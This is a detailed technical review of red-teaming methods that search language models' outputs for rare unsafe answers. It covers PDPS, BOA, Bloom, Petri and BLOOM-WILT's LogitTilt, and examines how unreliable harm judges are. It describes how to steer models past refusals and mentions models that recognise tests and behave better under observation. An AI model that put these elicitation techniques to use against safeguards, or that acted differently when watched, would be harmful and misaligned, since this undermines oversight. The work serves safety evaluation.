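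2. The software gives each beginning a quality score, which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Fluent text scores high and gibberish scores low.
3. It computes an embedding for each beginning, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. PDPS averages the model's hidden states, the internal values from which the model predicts the next token, taken from the last layer.
4. It measures the distance between every two beginnings as the angle between their embeddings.
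5. It selects 256 beginnings that score well on quality and lie far apart.
6. The model extends each of these by 64 tokens. The software repeats the scoring and selection to reduce them to 64, and the model extends the survivors by up to 384 tokens.

For a set of n beginnings, the selection step tries to maximize

(1/n) × Σ q(s) + λ × (2 / (n(n − 1))) × Σ d(s, t)

where q(s) is the quality of one beginning and d(s, t) is the distance between two. The first sum runs over the chosen beginnings and the second over every pair of them, so the formula is the average quality plus λ times the average distance. (This λ has nothing to do with the beam search penalty.) Hajra and colleagues set it to 64, which makes variety far more important than quality. A rise of 0.01 in the average distance counts as much as a rise of 0.64 in average quality, which can't exceed 1.

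There are more than 10^248 ways to choose 256 beginnings from 1,024, so the software can't compare them all. It uses a greedy algorithm, which builds the set one beginning at a time. At each step, it adds the beginning with the highest value of

q(s)/n + (λ / (n(n − 1))) × Σ d(s, t)

where the sum runs over the beginnings already chosen. The first choice depends on quality alone, so it will often be a typical refusal. Later choices are mostly beginnings that are far from the ones already in the set.

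If the distance satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route, the greedy algorithm always picks a set that scores at least half as high as the best possible set. This guarantee covers only the selection score in a single round, so PDPS may still find fewer than half of the unsafe answers, or none.

PDPS can't find an unsafe answer if the first step missed its beginning. It finishes each beginning it keeps only once, so its 64 answers are a subset of the 1,024 that plain sampling would have produced. If one beginning in 10,000 leads to an unsafe answer, the first pool has about a 10% chance of containing one. PDPS's advantage is in how it chooses which beginnings to keep. If ten of the 1,024 would lead to unsafe answers, a random choice of 64 would include at least one of the ten 48% of the time. A choice that favors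 variety should do much better, as long as the unsafe ones differ noticeably from the rest.

### What it costs

The 64-answer schedule uses at most

1,024 × 64 + 256 × 64 + 64 × 384 = 106,496 tokens

while 1,024 full answers of 512 tokens would use 524,288. PDPS therefore needs about 20% as many. Most of its budget, 62%, goes on the first beginnings, so finishing fewer answers saves very little. The schedule for 16 answers still uses 94,208 tokens.

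Running time also depends on how efficiently the hardware handles batches of different sizes. Hajra and colleagues measured it as a percentage of the time needed for 1,024 full answers. For Qwen3-14B, it was 29% with 512-token answers and about 8% with 4,096-token answers, where the short beginnings are a small part of the total. For Llama 2-13B, it ranged from 10% to 17%.

The token count is calculated as if every answer ran to full length, but many refusals are much shorter. Lin and colleagues found an average of about 23 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B. Plain sampling would therefore take less compute than calculated if the serving software starts a new answer as soon as an old one ends. Testers should measure this saving on their own system before relying on it.

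### How well it works

Hajra and colleagues tested PDPS on four open models, Llama 2 in its 7B and 13B sizes, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. They used 100 prompts from each of four benchmarks of harmful requests. The mean attack success rates over the 16 combinations of model and benchmark were:

| Method | 16 finished answers | 64 finished answers |
|---|---|---|
| PDPS | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Plain sampling | 0.45 | 0.70 |
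| Diverse beam search | 0.43 | 0.61 |

PDPS did best in every combination with 16 answers, but the size of its lead varied. On one benchmark, Llama 2-7B's rate was 0.77 with PDPS and 0.09 with plain sampling. On another, Qwen2.5-7B's rate was 0.89 with PDPS and 0.82 with plain sampling. PDPS with 64 finished answers nearly matched plain sampling with 1,024, which averaged a little under 0.97. The unsafe answers from PDPS were usually more varied in meaning than those from plain sampling, and Hajra and colleagues found them more useful for hardening.

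The table compares equal numbers of finished answers, which is fair if people have to read them. It is less fair to plain sampling if computing is the main constraint, because 64 PDPS answers use as many tokens as 208 full plain answers, and 16 PDPS answers use as many as 184. Hajra and colleagues don't report plain sampling at those sizes, but a rough interpolation between 64 and 1,024 answers suggests a success rate of about 0.8 at both 184 and 208. On that estimate, PDPS with 64 answers is still clearly better than plain sampling for the same number of tokens, but the benefit of PDPS with 16 answers is mainly that people have fewer answers to read.

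Small differences in these results don't mean much. For Llama 2-7B, PDPS with 64 answers scored 0.81 on one benchmark where 1,024 plain answers scored 0.73. PDPS only discards answers, so on average it can't beat keeping them all. The gap must come from chance or a difference in setup. With 100 prompts per benchmark, chance can easily move a result by several percentage points.

The absolute rates don't describe the original requests, because Hajra and colleagues added the same random text to the end of every prompt to get more varied answers. They did this for all three methods, so the comparison between them is still fair. The added text may be one reason why 1,024 plain answers exposed 98% to 100% of prompts for Qwen2.5-7B, while Angell and colleagues' 10,000 answers exposed only 63.9%. The two experiments also used different requests and judges.

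Unsafe answers were harder to find in a larger model, Qwen3-32B. On one benchmark, PDPS with 64 answers reached a success rate of 0.43, compared with 0.15 for plain sampling and 0.13 for diverse beam search. Plain sampling reached only 0.56 even with 1,024 answers. Hajra and colleagues then added a short phrase to each request that invites a compliant answer. PDPS rose to 1.00 and plain sampling to 0.99, while a single greedy answer reached 0.64. Once the added phrase had made failures common, the choice of search method hardly mattered. When a model's failures are very rare, testers may therefore find more of them by rewording the prompt than by improving how they search its answers.

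### What PDPS is likely to miss

PDPS depends on unsafe answers differing in meaning from refusals. Hajra and colleagues checked this by plotting the embeddings of 1,024 answers to each of several harmful prompts. The unsafe answers mostly formed separate clusters, but for one of the three Qwen2.5-7B prompts, the safe and unsafe answers overlapped considerably.

The assumption is reasonable when the choice is between refusing and giving dangerous instructions. It's much weaker for innocent questions with dangerous wrong answers. Two answers about a drug that differ only in the dose will have nearly the same embedding, so PDPS could easily discard the wrong one. PDPS would probably also miss answers that begin with a refusal and then comply. Lin and colleagues report that models often give such answers, and the first 64 tokens may look just like any other refusal.

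A developer could add a judge's score to the quality term so that the search favors beginnings that look harmful. This would probably find more failures of known kinds. Hajra and colleagues chose not to, because the search would miss failures the judge doesn't detect, which are among the most useful to discover.

### Systematic search

These methods can find an unsafe answer, but they can't show that none exists. Lin and colleagues tried to do both. Their program, BOA, treats the possible answers as a tree in which each branch is a choice of next token. It searches for a path that ends in an unsafe answer with a probability above a chosen threshold. The probability of any exact text shrinks quickly with length, so the threshold has to shrink too. BOA sets it at a fraction ε of the average probability of ordinary text of the same length, which Lin and colleagues measured on harmless prompts.

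BOA first draws ten ordinary answers, in case the prompt easily produces an unsafe one. If none is unsafe, it explores the tree. For each partial answer, it writes ten trial continuations of up to 200 tokens, and a judge scores how far each goes toward fulfilling the request. BOA uses the average score to choose which partial answer to extend next. For the first 20 tokens, it picks at random among all tokens that stay above the threshold, since following the model's own probabilities would lead back to a refusal. After that, it follows those probabilities so that the text stays coherent.

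Lin and colleagues ran BOA on eight open models and 128 harmful requests, with ε = 1 in 10,000 and a limit of ten minutes per request. They compared it with plain sampling that processed the same number of tokens. These four models show the range:

| Model | Plain sampling | BOA |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 24.2% |

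BOA found failures for more prompts with all four models, but the gain was less than four percentage points for three of them. It can also report that no unsafe answer exists above the threshold, once it has explored every path there without finding one.

BOA seldom completed its search with Llama 3.1 8B. It found a failure for 31 requests, ran out of time on 89, and searched only eight completely. With Llama 3.1 70B, it completed 58. The smaller model had more plausible tokens at each step (2.33 on average, against 1.77) and longer refusals (about 23 tokens, against 12). A tree with 2.33 branches per step has about 280 million paths after 23 steps, while one with 1.77 has about 950 after 12. The threshold removes many of these paths, but the difference shows why complete searches are practical only when refusals are short and the settings exclude most tokens.

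Even a complete search can find no unsafe answers when they make up a meaningful share of what users see, because a million different unsafe answers could each fall below the threshold. ε compares the probability of one exact text with that of typical text of the same length, which is itself extremely improbable. It is therefore not a failure probability, although Lin and colleagues describe ε = 1 in 10,000 as corresponding to a failure that may appear once in 10,000 answers. The result of a complete search also depends on the judge, the prompt and the settings, as the result of any clean run does. Lin and colleagues suggest that developers could use BOA to prove that no failures exist above a given probability, but the results better fit their description of it elsewhere as a tool for finding failures and not for verifying safety.

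### Searches that keep track of probability

PDPS and BOA deliberately choose unusual answers, so the share of unsafe answers they return isn't an estimate of the failure probability. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving each partial answer a weight. At regular intervals, the method groups similar partial answers, first by their hidden states and later by how harmful they look. It then gives each group about the same number of continuations and divides the group's total weight equally among them.

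For example, suppose two of 1,000 partial answers look likely to become unsafe. Each has a weight of 0.001, so their combined weight is 0.002. If the software makes a total of 100 copies of them, each copy gets a weight of 0.00002. If 30 copies end in unsafe answers, they add 0.0006 to the estimated failure probability. The estimate is correct on average even with poor grouping, but it is noisier.

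The method has had mixed results at finding failures. Liu and colleagues ran it on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 answers per prompt. For a request about illegal goods with a failure probability of 0.25%, 0.61% of the answers were unsafe, or about six where plain sampling would give two or three. For a hateful request with a failure probability of 3.8%, only 2.3% were unsafe, fewer than plain sampling would give. The method did far better on a tiny story-writing model with a failure probability of about 1 in 80,000, where one version of it made 77% of the final stories toxic. This suggests the method is most useful for very rare failures, but nobody has yet shown this on a large model.

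In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) start from a finished answer instead. They pick a point in the text, let the model rewrite everything after it, and accept or reject the new version by a rule that favors the rare behavior. Over many rounds, the text moves toward answers that plain sampling would almost never reach. They demonstrated this only on another small story model, searching for children's stories that are unusually hard to read.

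### Which method suits which tester

| Method | What the tester has to be able to do | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Send the same prompt many times | Measuring how often a prompt fails |
| Higher temperature | Set the temperature and, ideally, a token cutoff | A quick look for examples |
| Output Scouting | Set the temperature and read token probabilities | Collecting examples across a range of likelihoods |
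| Diverse beam search | Read the probabilities of all next tokens | Little, since PDPS found more in about the same time |
| PDPS | Continue partial answers and read hidden states | A small, varied set of failures to read or train on |
| BOA | Control every token | Prompts with short refusals and strict cutoffs |
| Weighted ensemble | Continue partial answers and read hidden states | Finding and estimating very rare failures together |

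A developer can use all of these methods but should normally begin with plain sampling at the settings users will get. If several hundred answers to a high-stakes prompt contain no failures, PDPS is a sensible next step. Its answers come from the model's own distribution at temperature 1, so they are more realistic than text produced at temperature 5. If the product uses a lower temperature or a cutoff, the developer should also check how likely each discovered answer is under those settings. With its limit of ten minutes per prompt, BOA can take up to 21 hours for 128 prompts, so it makes sense only for a few prompts where a single failure would be very serious.

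An outside auditor of an open model has the same choices. For a closed model, Hajra and colleagues suggest computing the embeddings and quality scores with a separate open model, though they haven't tested this. A bigger obstacle is that PDPS has to continue partial answers, which some of the newest interfaces don't allow. At $40 per million output tokens, the PDPS schedule would cost about $4 per prompt, but an auditor who can't continue partial answers would have to generate 1,024 full answers, for up to $21. The auditor could still apply the selection step to the finished answers and give human readers the 64 most varied. That would save reading time but not money, and the auditor should keep all 1,024 answers because the selected 64 can't give a failure rate.

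## Using a second model to write test conversations

Output search explores the answers to prompts that somebody has already chosen. If none of those prompts involves a user who slowly talks the model into confirming a delusion, neither plain sampling nor PDPS will show how the model handles such a user. Skapars and Manino (2026) point out in *BLOOM-WILT* that search methods usually start from lists of harmful requests, so they find single answers in which the model complies and miss cases where the model brings up harm without being asked.

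Writing more test cases by hand is slow, particularly for conversations, where each message depends on the model's last reply. An auditor, a second language model that invents situations and plays the user, can do much of this work. It adapts its messages to the replies of the tested model, called the target. This form of input search extends the test set to whatever situations the auditor can generate.

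### Bloom

Bloom, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, turns a written description of one behavior into a full test. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe four stages in *Bloom*:

1. Understanding: the auditor reads the description and any example conversations, then writes an account of how the behavior might appear and why it matters. Bloom reuses this account later, partly to stop the auditor from refusing the work.
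2. Scenarios: the auditor invents situations likely to bring out the behavior. Each specifies the user, the target's system prompt and any tools the target can use.
3. Conversations: the auditor plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target calls. It continues until the behavior appears or the conversation reaches a set length.
4. Scoring: a judge gives each conversation a score from 1 to 10 for how strongly the target showed the behavior.

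The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. To test this measure, Gupta and colleagues wrote system prompts that gave Claude models ten different quirks, such as excessive flattery. For nine of the ten quirks, Bloom clearly distinguished the prompted model from the same model without the prompt. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. But most of the quirks were common, so the experiment doesn't show that Bloom would catch a behavior that appears once in 10,000 conversations.

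One try per scenario isn't enough even for common behaviors. When Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times, scores varied a lot from run to run in the scenarios with middling averages. Testers should repeat these scenarios first, since a single low score may only mean that the target model happened to answer well.

### Petri

Petri, which Anthropic released two months before Bloom, is used to explore many behaviors at once. The tester writes seed instructions, each briefly describing a situation and what the auditor should try. The auditor then builds the setting and talks to the target over many turns. If an approach fails, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another. A judge scores the result on dozens of scales, such as deception of the user.

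In the first trial described in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), five auditors each ran 111 seed instructions once against each of 14 models. This covered many scenarios, but with only five conversations per model for each instruction, there is only about a 5% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 1% of the time. Anthropic also warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because many of the seed instructions aren't designed to bring out the behavior being scored.

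Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behavior and Bloom to measure how widespread it is. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that in May 2026 Anthropic gave Petri to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, and released Petri 3.0, which it integrated with Bloom. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents more than 170 seed instructions, 38 scoring scales and a default limit of 30 turns. Its *Petri Bloom*, the rebuilt version of Bloom, runs conversations of up to 15 turns and can generate variations of each scenario, for example by changing a name or making the user more desperate.

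Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an automated behavioral audit covering thousands of conversations, and its table of contents lists comparisons using Petri separately. The table of contents for the Claude Mythos Preview card has the same two entries. These audits already help developers compare releases. In later cards, Anthropic called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the automated audit and reported a slight regression for Mythos 5.1.

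### Revising the auditor's strategy

Bloom's auditor adapts within a conversation but learns nothing from one conversation to the next. BLOOM-WILT changes this and how the target's answers are sampled, but leaves Bloom's other three stages unchanged.

Skapars and Manino have the auditor run the same scenario several times. Before each new round, the auditor sees the last three conversations in full, along with the score and strategy of every earlier round. It then writes a new strategy and opening message, building on the strategy that has scored best so far. It makes small changes if the latest score is high and tries a different approach if it is low.

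An auditor could get a high score by simply asking the target to misbehave. Its instructions therefore forbid pressuring the target or suggesting what it should say, and the judge lowers the score when the user directly requests the behavior. Without these rules, the search would mostly find compliance failures that ordinary lists of harmful requests already cover.

### Tilting the token probabilities

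The other half of the method, LogitTilt, works on the target's answers. At each token, the software runs the target twice. One run sees only the conversation and gives each token its normal probability, p. The other run also sees a hidden instruction to show the behavior, usually with a short opening phrase that makes a refusal less likely, and gives the same token a probability q. The software then computes

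log p + β × log q

for every token and applies the softmax, which makes the new probability proportional to p × q^β. The strength β is zero for plain sampling, and higher values push harder toward the behavior. A token does well only if it's plausible in both runs. Before drawing, the software also excludes any token with a normal probability below 1 in 10,000.

Suppose a distressed user has written to the model, and the reply can open in three ways:

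| Opening of the reply | Normal probability | Probability with the hidden instruction | After tilting, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 95% | 1% | 7% |
| Vague and resigned | just under 5% | 39% | 93% |
| Openly harmful | 0.005% | 60% | excluded |

The tilt mostly selects the resigned opening, which the model would sometimes produce anyway, and the floor removes the opening it would almost never produce. The reply can then move toward harm in fairly ordinary steps.

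The floor applies to single tokens, so it can't guarantee a plausible answer. A 100-token answer in which every token had a probability of 1 in 10,000 would pass, even though its total probability would be 10^−400. Skapars and Manino therefore also limited β. For each combination of model and behavior, they tried values in steps of 0.5, up to 4, on 15 separate scenarios. They used the highest-scoring value among those that kept the average token probability within three percentage points of plain Bloom's.

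### Why on-policy examples are worth more

An on-policy answer is one the unmodified model would produce with non-negligible probability. A tester can easily force an unsafe answer instead, for example by ordering the model to play a cruel character, but such an answer may have little to do with how the model fails in normal use.

This matters most for repair. If the model would never have written the answers used for hardening, much of that effort goes into text users would never have seen. On-policy answers are also better evidence of what went wrong, and they give a filter examples of the kind of text it will have to catch. Skapars and Manino didn't retrain a model or build a filter, so their experiments don't measure how much on-policy answers improve either one.

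In tests of whether Qwen3.5-4B would encourage self-harm, sampling from the model with the hidden instruction alone, with no floor, produced the behavior almost every time, but the answers were less natural. The geometric mean of their tokens' normal probabilities was 13.4%, compared with 27.8% for plain Bloom and 37.1% for LogitTilt. Over 100 tokens, the difference between 13.4% and 37.1% amounts to a factor of about 10^44 in the answer's probability.

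LogitTilt's figure is higher than plain Bloom's partly because the formula makes sampling less random. If both runs gave identical probabilities, β = 1.5 would raise each one to the power of 2.5, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 0.4. When Skapars and Manino offset this with a higher temperature, the figure fell to 31.7%, still above plain Bloom's.

An answer can also have a high average token probability even when one of its tokens is very unlikely. If a 150-token answer has a typical token probability of 37%, replacing one token with a 1-in-10,000 choice lowers the average only to about 35%, but plain sampling would choose that token only once in 10,000 tries. Before using an example for training, a developer should look at the least likely tokens around the point where the answer turns unsafe.

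Examples from one model may be off-policy for another. The unsafe answers from Qwen3.5-4B had a typical token probability of 41.8% under Qwen but only 12% to 19% under the other three models. Harmless answers would probably also be somewhat less likely under the other models, but a developer is still better off collecting failures from the model it plans to repair.

### What BLOOM-WILT found

Skapars and Manino tested four open models of roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters on eight behaviors, including racial bias, dangerous medical advice and resisting shutdown. One of the eight, bringing up goblins in unrelated conversations, was a harmless control. They used 100 scenarios per behavior and three turns per conversation. A larger open model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, served as both auditor and judge.

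These are the results for Qwen3.5-4B and encouragement of self-harm, with the judge's scores converted to percentages:

| Method | Mean behavior score | Typical token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bloom, one try | 23.5% | 26.8% |
| Plain Bloom, best of eight | 51.0% | 27.5% |
| Revised strategy only | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| LogitTilt only | 99.5% | 37.1% |
| Full method | 100.0% | 40.0% |

Every method except the single try had about the same computing time, so the full method ran five rounds while plain Bloom ran eight. Almost all of the gain came from LogitTilt. Two older methods that search for text to add to the user's message scored 32% and 34%, lower than repeated tries in the same time. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 rescored the conversations, the full method got 94.1% and best-of-eight got 44.3%, so the advantage didn't depend on the original judge.

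This was the largest gain from output steering in the six combinations where Skapars and Manino compared all the methods. The full method beat best-of-eight in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behavior. Both losses were on Gemma-4-E4B, for self-harm encouragement and strategic deception. Three of the wins on that model were by two percentage points or less, which could easily be chance. Gemma sometimes refused even with the hidden instruction, at least for self-harm, and LogitTilt can do little when both runs favor a refusal.

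Revising the strategy didn't always help either. For dangerous medical advice from Llama-3.2-3B, LogitTilt alone scored 91.8% and the full method 81.5%. A developer with enough computing time should probably run both versions and keep the failures from each.

### What the score means

A score of 100% means that, for every scenario, the search found a conversation with the top score. It doesn't mean that the model encourages self-harm in all, or even most, such conversations. The auditor designed the situations to bring out the behavior, the tilt made unsafe answers more likely, and the software chose one of several attempts.

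Even the 23.5% from a single untilted try is an average of severity scores, not a failure rate. A harmless conversation usually scores about 10% because the judge's scale starts at 1. If 15 of 100 conversations scored 100% and the rest 10%, the average would be 23.5%, but 100 mildly worrying conversations could average the same.

Skapars and Manino also counted how many plain answers it took to match the score of one LogitTilt answer to the same message. The number ranged from 11 to 898 across six combinations of model and behavior, with a median of 48.5. For Qwen3.5-4B, it took 63 answers for political bias and 898 for self-harm encouragement, although LogitTilt had raised the scores by similar amounts. The size of the gain in score is therefore a poor guide to how rare the behavior was. The answers that plain sampling eventually found also differed from the ones LogitTilt favored, so the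 tilt probably misses some kinds of failure.

For the same reason, high scores can hide differences between models. With plain Bloom, Qwen3.5-4B scored more than 30 points lower than Llama-3.2-3B on encouraging self-harm, reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. With the full method, both models scored about 100% on the first two, and Qwen scored higher on the third. Skapars and Manino conclude that the two models are equally unsafe. The results show that both *can* fail in nearly every scenario, but Qwen may still fail less often in ordinary use.

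A developer can estimate the probability that a discovered conversation leads to an unsafe reply by stopping it just before that reply and sampling many ordinary answers at the settings users will get. This doesn't measure how often users have such conversations.

### Contrived scenarios

Auditor models often write situations that no real user would create. Anthropic found messages dated 2024 in a test of newer models, and simulated users who asked nearly six times as many questions per message as real users did. Such clues can lead a capable model to recognize the test and behave better than usual. Failures from unrealistic situations are also a poor guide to what needs fixing.

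In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), a classifier checks each of the auditor's moves and sends back any that look implausible to be rewritten. Together with better seed instructions, this cut signs of test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. However, some targets missed the opportunity to misbehave because the more realistic auditor introduced it later and surrounded it with ordinary material. A low score in a realistic test may therefore mean only that the target missed the opportunity, and testers should check for this before counting the score as a success.

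Building tests from real materials can help more directly. Anthropic has given the Petri auditor a collection of real system prompts, tool definitions and code to build on. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* goes further and tests a model inside the software of a coding agent, such as Claude Code, with the agent's real system prompt and tools, though the auditor still makes up most of the tool results. For chatbots, Skapars and Manino suggest starting from real users' messages and extending conversations to ten or more turns.

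### The limits of the auditor's imagination

An auditor can't test a situation that it never thinks of. Anthropic found in 2025 that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at producing variations on a person's idea. Today's models are probably better at inventing scenarios, but a long list of them can still consist of small variations on a few themes.

The choice of auditor can also bias the list. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write questions to test for political bias, GPT-5's questions were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. The choice affects the conversations too. A model secretly instructed to become more and more peppy scored only about one point higher than normal with GPT-5 as the auditor, compared with about six points higher with other auditors. A tester who used only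 GPT-5 might have missed the quirk.

Using two auditors from different companies is an easy precaution. Experts should also read the scenarios before the main run and add cases from user complaints and past incidents. Some conversations look like passes only because the auditor failed to test the target properly. In early trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro as auditor confused itself with the target in about 10% of conversations. Petri's judge can score auditor failure separately, and Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* recommends checking that score first and dropping or repeating the affected conversations.

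### Access and cost

Bloom and Petri only need to send messages and read replies, so an outside auditor can use them on a closed model. Meridian Labs warns that providers may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests, so the auditor should get permission first. The auditor can also revise the strategy between rounds with the same access. LogitTilt needs the probabilities of all possible next tokens and control over which one the software picks, so in practice only developers and people testing open models can use it.

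The cost of a conversation grows faster than its length because the auditor rereads everything before each message. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the auditor reads about 6,000 tokens over three turns and 465,000 over 30, unless the provider caches earlier text. According to Meridian Labs, the auditor usually uses the most tokens, and a weak auditor is the most common cause of disappointing results. It is therefore usually better to save money by using fewer turns than by choosing a cheaper auditor.

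BLOOM-WILT takes little compute on small models. A run of 100 scenarios took roughly 50 minutes on two workstation GPUs. For Qwen3.5-4B and self-harm encouragement, every scenario yielded a top-scoring conversation, so each example took about one minute of GPU time. For Gemma-4-E4B and dangerous medical advice, the mean score was 19.1%, so at most about ten of the 100 conversations could have received the top score, and each of those took at least ten minutes of GPU time.

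These figures leave out the search for a good β, which can take nine settings of 15 scenarios each, more than the main run. They also leave out people's time. At two minutes per conversation, reading 100 takes over three hours, several times as long as generating them.

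## Checking that the failures are real

Every search in the last two sections ends with a judge flagging some answers as unsafe. When failures are rare, most of those flags can be wrong even if the judge is right more than 99% of the time. People therefore need to read flagged answers before anyone estimates a failure rate or trains a model on the results.

### How small errors add up

A judge's false positive rate is the share of safe answers that it labels unsafe. Suppose this rate is 0.5%, the errors are independent, and every answer the model gives is safe. The chance of at least one false flag among N answers is then 1 − (1 − 0.005)^N, the same formula as for real failures. The judge would report a failure on 0.5% of prompts with one answer per prompt, 27% with 64 answers, and 99% with 1,024. ASR@N would therefore rise with N, just as it does for a model that really fails.

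If a judge checks 1,024 answers per prompt, its false positive rate has to be below about 1 in 20,000 to keep false failures to 5% of prompts. By the rule of three, showing that a judge meets this threshold takes about 60,000 safe answers with no false flags.

Now suppose the model does fail, once in 1,000 answers, and the judge catches 90% of unsafe answers (its sensitivity). Among 10,000 answers, ten are unsafe and the judge flags nine of them. It also flags about 50 of the 9,990 safe ones. Only nine of the 59 flags are right, so the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 15%. The same judge does much better when failures are common:

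| True failure rate | Correct flags in 10,000 answers | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 900 | 45 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 50 | 65% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 | 50 | 2% |

A judge can agree closely with people on a benchmark where half the answers are harmful and still have low precision in an audit of rare failures.

Real judges don't spread their errors evenly, though. In Angell and colleagues' experiment, the StrongREJECT judge flagged none of Olmo-3-7B's 10,000 answers for 82% of the prompts. That is about 2.6 million answers without a false flag, which would be practically impossible if the judge wrongly flagged 0.5% of safe answers on every prompt. Plain refusals are easy to label, so the errors probably come mostly from answers that begin to help, wander off the subject or turn incoherent, and some prompts produce many more of these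 than others. The 99% figure is therefore a worst case, but an auditor still can't assume that the flags on the other 18% of prompts are correct.

### Four judges and 6,642 human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the most detailed check of how judges handle such answers. The researchers gave 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used five methods: repeated sampling of the plain request, two methods that search for text to add to it, rewriting by a second model, and best-of-N. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 copies of a request, each with random changes to its characters, and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful.

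People then labeled 6,642 answers on a scale from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers labeled 2,370 themselves and paid outside labelers for the rest. The outside labelers had to pass a ten-question quiz. When the researchers reviewed 90 of their assignments, they agreed with the labelers about whether the answer was harmful in 95% of cases.

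The text gives 1,437 answers as harmful ("78%") and 5,205 as harmless ("22%"), but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total, so the percentages appear to be swapped. The scores support this reading. Each score from 1 to 5 was less common than the one below it, so the two harmless levels must hold at least 40% of the answers, so they can't be only 22%. About four in five of the labeled answers were therefore harmless, although the StrongREJECT judge had flagged all of them.

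The researchers next tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier. They used 2,746 of the answers, half harmful and half harmless for each combination of model and method, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Average accuracy was only slightly better, at 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures). Accuracy also varied by combination. With repeated sampling of plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right on 45% of answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Overall, answers from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge.

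Changing the threshold wouldn't have helped much. JailJudge gives each answer a score, and for Llama 3.1 8B, a harmful answer scored higher than a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the method, where 50% is chance.

The judge's errors changed which method looked strongest. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest attack success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the judge's precision for that method. Best-of-N made thousands of tries per request, so it had far more chances to produce an answer that the judge wrongly counted as a success.

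Hajra and colleagues used a single HarmBench classifier to measure PDPS's success rates. PDPS deliberately keeps unusual answers, which a classifier may be most likely to misclassify. Its success rates could therefore be too high, and part of its lead over plain sampling could come from the classifier making more errors on PDPS's answers.

### Only flagged answers had labels

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human reviewers read only answers that the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged. Most of the unflagged answers were refusals, and reading them would have used up the budget. But this means that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless answer in the test, so the other four judges were tested only on hard cases.

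For example, suppose a run of 10,000 answers contains 9,800 plain refusals and 200 flagged answers, half of them harmful. A judge that gets every refusal right and 55% of the flagged answers right is 99.1% accurate over the whole run, but it would score close to chance in this study.

The finding still matters because the 200 answers are the ones an auditor needs help with. It shows that these four judges are nearly useless for checking another judge's flags, but not how they would perform as the first judge in an audit or how many harmful answers the StrongREJECT judge missed. Correcting a success rate with these labels can only lower it, even if the missed failures would have raised it.

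### When sampling survives the correction

Beyer and colleagues checked their own results for the same problem and got more reassuring results. Two people labeled 400 answers that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged. They found that 59% of the single greedy answers were harmful, compared with 54% of the answers that were the only one flagged in a many-sample run, where a false flag matters most.

They then estimated, for each prompt, the chance that at least one flagged answer was truly harmful. Most successful runs had several, so the correction made little difference. These are the results for GCG, one of the methods that add text to the prompt:

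| Model | 50 answers, uncorrected | 50 answers, corrected | One answer, uncorrected | One answer, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 73% | 70% | 25% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 62% | 32% | 25% |
| Llama 2 7B, extra safety training | 37% | 35% | 6% | 5% |

The corrections to the single-answer rates look too small. Beyer and colleagues say they multiply by the precision of 59%, which would lower Llama 3.1 8B's rate from 32% to 19%, but their published corrected rates are about 79% of the uncorrected ones. Fixing this would make the advantage of sampling larger.

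Part of the disagreement comes from what each team corrected. If a tester stops at the first flagged answer, each successful prompt has one flag, and multiplying the success rate by the precision is right. If the tester keeps sampling, a prompt with k flags has at least one real failure with probability 1 − (1 − precision)^k, provided that the errors are independent:

| Flagged answers on the prompt | Chance that at least one is real, precision 22% | Precision 54% |
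|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 54% |
| 3 | 53% | 90% |
| 5 | 71% | 98% |
| 12 | 95% | over 99.9% |

*A Coin Flip for Safety* includes a similar calculation and also recommends collecting several flagged answers per request. Leo Schwinn worked on both papers.

The gap between 22% and 54% is harder to explain, since both teams checked flags from the StrongREJECT judge. The mix of answers is a more likely cause than the labeling rules. Precision falls when real failures are rare, and Best-of-N can draw thousands of answers to requests that almost never succeed. Beyer and colleagues mostly drew 50 answers after much more effective changes to the prompt. The labeling rules probably aren't the reason, because the study with the lower figure counted partial compliance, and even instructions that wouldn't work, as harmful, which should have raised its figure.

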